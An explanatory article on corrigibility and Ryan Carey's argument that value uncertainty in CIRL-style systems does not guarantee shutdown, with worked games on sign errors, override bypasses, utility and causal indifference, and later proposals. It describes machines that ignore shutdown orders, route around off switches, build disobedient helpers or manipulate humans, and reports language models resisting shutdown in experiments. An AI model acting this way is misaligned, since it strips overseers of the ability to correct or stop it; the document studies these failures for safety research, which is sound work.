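# Ryan Carey on corrigibility and the limits of value uncertainty

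## Corrigibility, and why an uncertain machine might defer to people

In AI safety research, corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept, and not undermine, human attempts to correct it or shut it down. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can stop the program and rewrite it, but a sufficiently capable system could predict that someone is about to stop it and act on that prediction. One well-known proposal is to leave such a system uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an order to stop as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

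Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected to that proposal in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). He was then an assistant research fellow at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which presented the work in its announcement, *New paper*, as a response to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2018 he worked with the research organisation Ought on machine prediction of slow, considered judgments, and co-authored *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* with Evans, Stuhlmüller and others. He returned to shutdown in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024).

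Carey claims that uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to obey a shutdown order only if its model of those preferences is sound. If the model contains an error that further evidence does not correct, the machine can remain uncertain and still calculate that carrying on is the best option.

### What corrigibility requires

Discussions of corrigibility usually start from the definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should tend to repair it or at least notify the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any system it builds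 must be corrigible too.

These criteria are informal, so the same paper sets a narrower problem that allows some mathematics. A machine acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. It always picks the action with the highest expected score on a utility function *U*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The programmers have a first attempt at writing down their ordinary goals, which they do not fully trust. They want to build from it a *U* that meets five conditions:

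1. *U* gives the machine an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. *U* gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. *U* gives it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the machine pursues the programmers' ordinary goals.

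Carey's 2017 paper tests value learning against the first four criteria. The fifth rules out a machine that is safe only because it never does any work.

A goal-directed system can fail these conditions without anything like a survival instinct. Suppose that finishing a task scores 10 and stopping scores 0. A machine that expects the programmers to press the button does better by blocking it, as long as doing so takes less than 10 off its score. The machine also has a reason to protect its goal. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, it still judges the proposed change by its current goal, and usually counts the change as a loss. Soares and colleagues point out that this can give it a reason to deceive the people who want to fix it. Raising the score for stopping to 20 creates a different problem, because the machine then gains by getting someone to press the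 button, perhaps by doing harm until they do.

### Learning what people want

That arithmetic assumes the machine's goal is settled. A value learning system is instead uncertain what people want, learns it from evidence such as their instructions, and acts on its best estimate. Soares and colleagues doubted this remedy in 2015. They imagined a machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can complain if it does something alarming. The machine would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

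The Berkeley group thought more highly of the idea and gave it a precise form. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a game, CIRL for short, between a human and a machine who share one payoff, the human's reward. The reward depends on a number θ, the reward parameter, which the human knows and the machine does not. Both players start from the same probability distribution over θ. At each step, both act and observe each other's actions, and the machine revises its probabilities.

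In one of the paper's examples, a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The machine can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. So the machine does best by making only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. The human can make only two items, but the machine can learn something about θ from which ones she chooses. Because the two share a payoff, she has a reason to make her choice informative.

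The machine's objective in this scheme is always to maximise the human's reward. Its estimate of what that involves changes, but it does not acquire the human's desires. If a person's behaviour in the morning reveals that she wants coffee, the machine should learn to make her some, not to want coffee too.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this set-up to ask when a machine would leave its own off switch working. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its intended action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. The action's value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative, and the machine has only a probability distribution over *U*.

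Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Now suppose it defers to a human who is rational, meaning that she permits the action exactly when it is good for her. She permits it with probability 0.6, for a result of +10, and otherwise presses the switch, for a result of 0. Deferring is therefore worth 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once, the machine's next best option. The difference is the expected loss (0.4 × 10) that the human's veto prevents.

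The gain shrinks as the machine becomes surer that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row the human's decision can no longer tell the machine anything, and it gains nothing by waiting.

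The general theorem has the same shape. Write Δ for the gain from deferring over the better of the other two options. If the human is rational, then

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) } ≥ 0,

where E stands for an average and P for a probability, both taken over the machine's beliefs. In the example the two terms are 6, the benefit that the machine would forgo by switching itself off, and 4, the harm that it would risk by acting unasked. The smaller one is the gain. Δ is strictly positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action's being good and some to its being bad. Even a machine that is 99 per cent confident does slightly better to ask.

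It matters here that the human's choice depends on *U*. If a coin toss replaced her, deferring in the example would be worth half of 2, or 1, which is less than acting at once. A random interruption, such as a lightning strike, carries no information about whether the action was a good idea.

### When the human makes mistakes

People fall somewhere between the rational human and the coin. Suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring in the example is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.4. For a machine that is 90 per cent sure the action is good, the limit on *e* drops to 0.1. With these payoffs, a machine that thinks the action is probably good defers exactly when the human is less likely to err than the action is to be bad. At complete certainty the limit is zero, so any chance of a mistaken veto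 is a reason to bypass the human. "The Off-Switch Game" proves in general that a machine certain of *U* finds waiting optimal only if the human is rational.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human is "noisily rational" and mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes

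Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better for her. A "correction" is any case in which she overrides the machine's best guess. The subtracted term is the expected loss from overrides if they were random. The other term is the gain from her overriding worse actions more often than better ones, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, the toddler's judgment is poor, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

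### From one decision to many

The off-switch game covers a single action that the human can veto. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the analysis in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) to a human who gives an order at every step, which the machine can follow or do something else instead. The reward for each action is a weighted sum of the action's features, with unknown weights θ. To keep the mathematics tractable, they assume that one step does not affect the next.

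They measure the machine's "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earns on average over doing as told. (They too write this as Δ, but the off-switch paper's Δ measures the benefit of deferring.) Their first theorem concerns the best possible machine, which updates its probabilities on all the orders so far and acts on the resulting average of θ. Its advantage is never negative, because following the order is one of its options, and choosing the best option by a correct estimate cannot do worse on average than following the order. They also prove that this machine obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's orders are always optimal, so the machine can rule out any value of θ under which the latest order is not the best action.

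In the earlier example, whether the machine obeys depends on how often the human errs. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, an order to stop raises the probability that the action is bad from 0.4 to about 0.86, and the machine stops. If she errs 45 per cent of the time, the same order raises it only to about 0.45, so the action still looks worthwhile and the machine goes ahead. As evidence about θ accumulates, the machine follows a shrinking share of a noisily rational human's orders, until it follows only the optimal ones. Milli and colleagues found this decline in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

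The machine's deference or independence is guaranteed to serve the human only if its posterior, meaning its probabilities for θ after it has taken the evidence into account, is correct. For that, the prior must give the true value of θ some probability, and the reward function that θ enters into must be the right one. Carey attacks the assumption that the reward function is right, with cases in which a faulty one removes the machine's incentive to shut down.

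The human must also be rational, or close enough to it given how uncertain the machine is. And the instruction has to be informative, meaning that it changes the machine's probabilities about which actions are good. In the example, the probability would stay at 0.4 if the human erred half the time or told the machine something it already knew. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related limitation, that the off switch is the only source of information about the objective in their game. A machine that could discover the sign of *U* by other means might disable the switch, check the sign, and then decide. In the worked example, that would earn it 6, the same as deferring.

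### Why deferring only when it helps can be a merit

Under the proposal's assumptions, the machine needs no special code for shutdown, since obedience follows from its one objective of serving the human. With a rational human, it gains nothing by disabling the switch or by switching itself off, two conditions that are hard to meet together with a fixed reward for stopping. It also has a reason to consult the human, because announcing a plan and waiting is its most valuable option. Soares and colleagues had required a machine to tolerate correction but only preferred that it assist. In *Human Control*, which introduced Carey's own variant of corrigibility, "shutdown instructability", Carey and Everitt (2023) accept that CIRL satisfies all of the 2015 criteria in some toy problems.

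The proponents do not see it as a defect that this obedience is conditional, because a machine that always does as told can never do better than the person instructing it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should yield to its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A blindly obedient car would treat the two interventions alike, while a value learning system can tell them apart because the owner's is much better evidence of what would be good for the people in the car.

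A designer can make a machine more deferential by making it less sure of itself, but too much doubt makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who programs a machine for customers with varying preferences, and found that the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, its usefulness fell as its uncertainty grew, and fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. On their account, the right amount of deference is the amount that results from an accurate estimate of how much the machine does not know. Milli and colleagues wanted machines that eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but they advised designers to err on the side of obedience for now because models of human preferences will almost certainly contain mistakes.

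## How an error in the machine's model removes its reason to shut down

Carey starts from the possibility that the first version of an advanced AI system contains mistakes and that its designers will still need to redirect it. Because a value learning system treats an order as evidence about θ, an order to shut down has an effect only if it changes the machine's ranking of its actions. People write the reward function and the prior that produce this ranking, and can get either wrong. Carey then shows that one small mistake can leave the machine with a ranking that no order will change.

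Carey alters the order-giving model of Milli and colleagues, in which the machine is missing only the value of θ. His version is called a "supervision POMDP with imperfection" (a POMDP is a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which some facts are hidden). In it, θ and the machine's reward function are both drawn at random before play begins, and the machine does not know that its function may differ from the human's. It assumes that the human orders the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. The machine can also enter an off state, but only from certain "button states". For each game, Carey asks whether any strategy would give the human a positive reward on average.

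### A wrong sign

In the first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the machine's one real choice is between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The machine has the correct function with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the machine calculates 2 + 52θ.

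| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine calculates it | 2 | 54 |

A machine with the correct function responds readily to orders. Without an order, it values the risky action at −24 on average and chooses the safe one. It prefers the risky action only when its probability that θ is 1 falls below 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. An order to take the risky action lowers that probability from 50 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent, so the machine obeys and the human receives 2.

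The faulty machine compares 1, the value of playing safe, with 2 + 52*p*, its expected value for the risky action, where *p* is its probability that θ is 1. The second figure is always at least 2, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human's orders also stop being evidence about θ. Under the faulty function the risky action is best at either value of θ, so the machine can explain an order to play safe only as one of the human's rare mistakes, which are equally likely at either value. Its probabilities therefore stay at 50–50, as they were at the start, but it now values the risky action at either 2 or 54, when the true value if θ is 1 is −50.

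The version that Carey published in 2018 sets out the probabilities of the four possible combinations. If the human always gives the order that is best for her, they work out as follows:

| Machine's function | θ | Probability | Machine's action | Human's reward | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | Risky | 2 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
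| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | Risky | 2 | 0.1 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | Risky | −50 | −2.5 |

The total is −1.05. Carey's own proof is shorter. The last case alone contributes −2.5, and the other cases cannot make up the loss because no outcome in the game is worth more than 2. The overall loss depends on the numbers he chose. If the probability of the sign error were below about 5.9 per cent, the human would gain on average, but the faulty machine would still disregard her orders however rare the error was.

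The second game adds an off switch. The risky path now leads through a button state, where the human can order the machine to shut down for a reward of 0. If θ is 1 she should do so, because 0 is much better than −50. But the faulty machine is free to decline, and it compares 0 with a figure that it puts at 2 or 54. It carries on, the human loses 50 as before, and the average stays at −1.05. (A machine with a hard-coded override would have stopped.)

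### Why the earlier theorems lapse

In the off-switch game, the gain from deferring can be no larger than the expected harm that the human's veto would prevent. The faulty machine assigns no probability to harm, so it expects no gain. If there is even a small chance that the human will veto a good action by mistake, the machine expects a loss from deferring. It is very uncertain about how much good the action would do, but this gives it no reason to defer, because it is sure the action would be no worse than stopping.

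The guarantee that Milli and colleagues proved also no longer applies, because it requires a correct posterior. In Carey's games the machine starts with the right prior over θ, but it interprets every order through the wrong reward function, so its posterior is wrong and further orders do not bring it closer to the truth. When the machine departs from the human's orders, it can then leave her much worse off.

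He adds that a faulty prior would cause the same problem, and that a faulty discount rate (the weight a machine gives to later rewards) would cause a related one. In the first game, a machine with the correct function but a prior under which θ is certainly 0 will always value the risky action at 2, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A prior that strongly favors 0 without ruling out 1 is less serious. If the machine assumes that one order in 200 is wrong, a single order to play safe multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. That is enough to make the machine obey unless its prior probability that θ is 1 was below about 1 in 10,000. In that case a second order might be enough, if the human had time to give one.

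### An error that a trial period misses

Milli and colleagues had already proposed a check for bad models, which they called policy mixing. The machine follows every order for a fixed trial period, then checks how well its model predicted those orders. It starts acting on its own estimates if the predictions were accurate, and otherwise defers to the human from then on. This would catch the sign error in a repeated version of the first game, because when θ is 1 the human keeps ordering the safe action while the faulty model keeps predicting the risky one.

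Carey describes an error that the check would miss. At every step a human chooses between a better action, *a*⁺, and a worse one, *a*⁻. The machine represents both as a single action, *a*, and performs *a*⁻ whenever it decides on *a*. During the trial the human picks *a*⁺ each time, the machine records *a* each time, and its predictions are perfect. After the trial it performs *a*⁻ at every step, so losses accumulate until the game ends. A longer trial would not reveal the error, because the check compares only the machine's labels, which are the same for both actions. If *a*⁺ is the act of shutting down, the machine can ignore shutdown orders permanently while its record of predicting the human remains perfect.

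### Other ways to lose deference

A better-known objection to relying on uncertainty is the problem of fully updated deference, which MIRI put to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. An uncertain machine may do better to study people until it has learned all it can, and then act, than to obey them. At that point it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. People can help it with the colour, but their objection to the paperclips has no bearing on anything it is uncertain about.

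Fully updated deference concerns a machine that is no longer uncertain, whereas Carey's machine still considers the two values of θ equally likely when it refuses to stop. Learning θ would also affect the two problems differently. A machine with the correct function that became certain of θ would need no instructions in the first game, since it would play safe whenever θ was 1, so its loss of deference would be harmless. If the faulty machine somehow learned that θ was 1, its estimate of the risky action would rise to 54. Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous mainly when the machine has converged on the wrong values, and an uncorrectable error of Carey's kind is one way that can happen.

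In the sign-error games, the machine disregards the human's orders even if they are always right, so the failure does not come from human irrationality.

Repeated play and feedback that reduces the payoff can also weaken deference, again without any error in the model. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds and the human responds to the machine's first proposal by ordering it to shut down. Obeying is worth 0 from then on. If a second action has an even chance of being worth 2 a round, the machine does better to sit out the first round and propose that action next, which is worth 0.5 × 2 × 9 = 9. The human can remove this incentive if she can also answer "don't do that, but stay on", because an order to shut down would then imply that nothing else was worth trying. In the off-switch example, a machine that is 99 per cent sure of an action gains only 0.1 by asking, so it will go ahead unasked if asking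 reduces the payoff by 0.2. In both cases the machine may have calculated correctly, and the human may be better off on average because it did not defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) list single-round play and feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff among the assumptions that later work relaxed. They credit Carey with relaxing a different assumption, that the human and the machine share exactly the same payoff.

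### Later results on uncertainty and deference

Garber and colleagues relaxed one more assumption, that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant does not know which version it runs, but it knows whether the code it has obtained was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

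| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Even though the human is perfectly rational and the machine's model is correct, the machine bypasses her half the time in the best arrangement for both. Garber and colleagues also found games in which giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

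The philosophical paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. One is that it might not value learning. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never leaves an agent worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by the standard rule. Some decision theories that give extra weight to the worst case lead an agent to avoid information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a capable machine would have reason to doubt that it will always update exactly.

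The other reason is that the human's signal might mislead. Neth imagines an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, perhaps because of a noisy line or self-deception, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. The assistant then does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The threshold is lower for a machine that starts out more confident.

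This is the problem of the error-prone human again, but Neth draws a conclusion from it that supports Carey. Going ahead without asking may be sensible if the assistant's prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning can produce terrible decisions if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, yet the right prior over preferences is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function.

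Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend uncertainty in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that when a human makes random errors in choosing between options of similar value, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to defer but does not guarantee that it will. They also describe how ordinary training data can distort the machine's model of a person. If she has two conflicting values and the data collection forces her to choose one option every time, she may choose differently on different days and so appear error-prone when she is not. A machine without uncertainty would then have a reason to bypass a fully rational person.

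Their proofs assume that the prior is common knowledge, meaning both players know it and each knows that the other knows it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper with a similar model, concedes that this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications. So these results do not cover the case that worries Carey, in which the prior or the reward function is wrong and the machine cannot tell.

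### Replies to Carey

One remedy is to give the machine a broader prior that allows for its reward function being wrong. This works well against the sign error. Suppose the faulty machine assigned a 10 per cent chance to the sign being a minus, and assumed as before that one order in 200 is wrong. A single order to play safe would raise its probability that the risky action is harmful from 5 per cent to about 91 per cent, and it would obey. Even an initial chance of about half of one per cent would be enough to make it obey.

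Somebody must think of the sign error before the prior can include it. Carey replies that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and keep working in every future situation where the machine's values might go wrong. The confused action labels show how an error can fall outside the prior altogether. A broader prior is worth having because it reduces the number of mistakes that disable the off switch, but designers cannot tell from the model itself how many remain.

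The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, is more optimistic about imperfect systems. He describes a machine that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it stay correctable. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it to at that moment, and it can predict this without an accurate model of her deeper values. Such a machine would also tend to improve. Even a rough model of her preferences would include her wish for a more accurate one, so the machine would help her correct its model and would build successors closer to what she wants. Christiano calls corrigibility a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that designers only need to get close enough for later corrections to fix the remaining errors.

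Christiano also criticises CIRL. He says that when a machine is corrigible only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight divergence can turn the two into adversaries, and he expects this of CIRL because its model will inevitably be misspecified. He and Carey disagree mainly about which errors are likely. The faulty machine in the sign-error games is outside the basin of attraction, because it treats an order to stop as a human mistake and detects no error of its own to correct. Christiano hopes that a machine that is good at predicting people will rarely make that mistake, and that designers will see plenty of evidence about it while systems are still weak. He grants that if machines have to learn corrigibility, their learning can fail, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures.

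In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) treats CIRL as a standard solution. He reasons that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that something terrible may happen, so a machine that cares about human preferences should become much more worried when it receives one. Critics who reject this, he argues, must state and defend the assumption that machines will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people express them emphatically. He is disputing the claim that machines would resist shutdown on the way to an existential catastrophe, which is much stronger than anything Carey set out to prove.

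The sign error is such a confusion, and emphasis does not help because the faulty machine assigns an urgent order to stop the same probability at both values of θ. But Carey stipulated the error's 10 per cent probability as part of his example. He argues that some misspecification is realistic, without estimating how often it would block shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that they would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Three of the thirteen models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. These models do not calculate with an explicit θ, so the experiment cannot test Carey's mechanism,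 but it does suggest that clear instructions often work and that their effect varies a lot between systems.

Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where all other assurances have failed, such as when the machine is already ignoring its operators' instructions. If it is ignoring them because its model of what they want is wrong, a button that works through the same model is likely to fail at the same time. One could object that every method fails if someone builds it wrongly, so it is unfair to hold this against value learning in particular. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work for any button to work. But he objects to a button that works only if there is no critical error in the prior, the reward function or the way the machine classifies its actions, when it could depend on one small module that people can verify.

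## Building in shutdown instead of relying on the machine's uncertainty

Such a module would carry out a shutdown order whatever the machine believed about people's preferences. Carey tries a simple version in the sign-error game, where one machine in ten wrongly values a risky action at up to 54 when it may be worth −50. He then looks at how a machine could get around the override, and at rewards that might discourage this.

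### An override and three attempts to protect it

With the override, the machine still chooses its actions by value learning, but it always shuts down if the human orders it to in a button state, and it knows this about itself. The human can now order the safe action, then order shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. A sound machine takes the safe action, for a reward of 1, and a faulty one shuts down, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, whereas without the override it was negative whatever she did. If she also uses what she knows about θ, and lets the machine take the risky action when θ is 0, the average rises to 1.45.

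The override works only in the button state, so Carey next adds a path that bypasses that state. The faulty machine takes this path because, although it expects the human to order a shutdown only by rare mistake, even a rare mistake is worth avoiding when the detour has no downside. When θ is 1, the human again loses 50, and her average payoff is negative whatever she orders.

A designer could respond by giving the machine a large reward for shutting down. The reward makes the faulty machine shut down, but it makes the sound machine shut down too. The human values shutdown at 0, so the whole game is worth 0 to her.

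Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward for shutting down more carefully. The machine receives whatever it would have expected from carrying on, so it should neither seek nor avoid the button. In Carey's simplest version, the reward equals what the machine expects once it has reached the button state. A faulty machine that expects 28 from the risky path, the average of 2 and 54, therefore gets 28 for stopping. If the detour lowers its expected reward even slightly, it goes through the button state, and the human's simple plan is worth 0.9 again. But the machine might gain slightly by avoiding the button if it finds another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. It then always takes the detour, and the human's average is negative again.

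| Version of the game | Value to the human | Condition on shutdown incentives that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Negative | The machine should have an incentive to shut down when told |
| Override | 0.9 | None |
| Override, with a way around it | Negative | It should have no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button, or to build agents that do not obey |
| Large reward for shutting down | 0 | It should have no incentive to press the button itself |
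| Utility indifference, avoidance costs a little | 0.9 | None |
| Utility indifference, avoidance gains a little | Negative | The same two as for the way around the override |

The table includes the condition about other agents because Carey also reads the detour as a kind of self-modification. A machine that avoids the button state is like one that removes the parts it would need to play safe or shut down. If it will remove those parts from itself for a small gain, it has no reason to preserve them in a successor.

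He considers another version in which the payment keeps adjusting so that the machine is always indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. The machine's objective then often doesn't determine what it will do. The designer could break ties by having it defer to the human, but a machine in a button state would always face a tie, so it would always defer, and giving it autonomy would have little point. Carey leaves the problem unresolved. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) later proved three theorems showing that agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often act to block a press of the button or to cause one, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The theorems suggest that the difficulty is general.

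### What Carey asks for

Carey sets three requirements for a value learning system with a small, verified shutdown module. The module must be able to override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command. The system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and it should have some small incentive to keep it. These requirements should hold across a broad range of errors in the reward function, the prior and the set of available actions.

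The override alone meets only the first requirement. Meeting the last one would deliberately attach a small penalty to avoiding the button, which the favourable version of utility indifference does only by luck.

Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL, but he did not construct one. The hard part is that verifying the module does not verify the machine's incentive to keep it. If the machine gets a bonus of 1 for keeping the module and the faulty reward function assigns 2 to removing it, the machine will remove it.

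### Causal indifference and the manipulated human

In their 2023 paper, Carey and Everitt discuss another weakness of utility indifference. When the machine chooses its first action, the compensation cancels out whatever would follow a shutdown order, so the machine plans as though no order will come. Suppose it can build a helper that raises its task reward from 10 to 11 but will not stop when told. It builds the helper, because the drawback matters only if a shutdown order comes, and the machine ignores that case when it plans.

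Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, makes the machine plan for both instructions. It chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[task reward | do(continue)] + E[shutdown reward | do(stop)].

Here "do" means that the instruction arrives from outside, whatever the machine has done, so the machine gains nothing by trying to change which instruction it gets. The shutdown reward is a large penalty if the machine or any of its helpers is still running. With a penalty of 100, building the helper scores 11 − 100 = −89 and not building it scores 10, so the machine doesn't build it. Causal indifference therefore gives the machine a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building agents that would disobey. It also covers instructions that the machine thinks it will never receive, whereas the guarantee for utility indifference holds only if every instruction has some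 probability.

Both methods distort the machine's view of risk. Either machine would accept a bet in which it gains 1 if the human lets it continue and loses 1,000 if she stops it, because its task reward does not count when she stops it. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, an online post about a related design, raises the possibility that bets with outsiders could restore the machine's motive to manipulate the button.

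A more basic problem is that a machine can be indifferent to the human's instruction and still interfere with it. Carey and Everitt's proofs for the two methods assume that an indifferent machine leaves the human vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever the information she has implies that stopping is better than continuing. Their Example 25 shows what can happen when this assumption is false. A human is equally likely to want the machine to shut down or continue. She gives the instruction that matches her preference if the machine leaves her alone, but if it manipulates her, she may not ask for shutdown when she wants it, and she then loses 4 units of utility when the machine continues. Manipulating her also earns the machine more of its ordinary reward.

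Both kinds of indifferent machine manipulate her and then do exactly as she says. They manipulate her for the extra reward and are indifferent to the side effect, which is that she doesn't order a shutdown. Her expected value is −1/4, below the neutral level of 0. The override would not have helped her either, since it responds only to a shutdown order and in the worst case she never gives one.

### Making deference a separate part of the objective

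Two proposals from 2025 separate the machine's reason to defer from its estimate of what is valuable. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the machine five scores. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. The machine maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for violating a higher priority.

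Suppose task rewards lie between −10 and 10, and any side effect that counts at all receives the full penalty of −1. Weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so acting unasked costs 2 × 43 = 86. The most the machine could gain in return is 44 on truthfulness, 21 on side effects and 20 on the task, a total of 85. (It can gain nothing on the off switch, because waiting leaves the switch alone.)

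Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, this machine's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch working and tell the truth, and to pursue its task only within those limits. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or has different information from the machine, two situations in which a value learning system may bypass her. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that the result does not require the machine to be uncertain about her preferences.

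This design still works despite Carey's sign error if the error affects only the task score. The proof depends only on the score's bounds, so the machine still asks permission for the risky action and the human can refuse. True rewards in Carey's game run from −50 to 2, but the faulty function produces 54, so a designer who set the weights for rewards of up to 50 would also have to cap the score to keep it within the bounds.

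Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the size of the errors in the machine's objective and planning, which is reassuring when the errors are small. But a flipped sign in the deference score, one of the safety scores, is a large error. In the example, the machine would lose 43 for waiting and gain 43 for acting unasked.

The machine also asks permission for everything it does, which is close to the total deference that Carey thought would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system. The extension to many rounds assumes that each safety margin is larger than anything the machine could gain or lose in later rounds. But the margin against side effects is always smaller than the weight on the side-effect score, while the total score in a single later round can vary by more than nine times that weight. The assumption can therefore hold only if the machine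 values a reward one round away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, which would make it unsuitable for most useful long-term tasks.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts an existing goal into one that makes a machine accept correction. The method first lets the machine refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into disabling its off switch. The new goal then rewards each action immediately. The reward is the action's expected value under the original goal if the machine were to refuse corrections, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts them. The machine optimizes only for this immediate reward, so it has no further reason to stay on.

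Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, the bonus is 0.1 and the human is going to order a stop:

| Machine's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept an order to stop | 9 | 9.1 |
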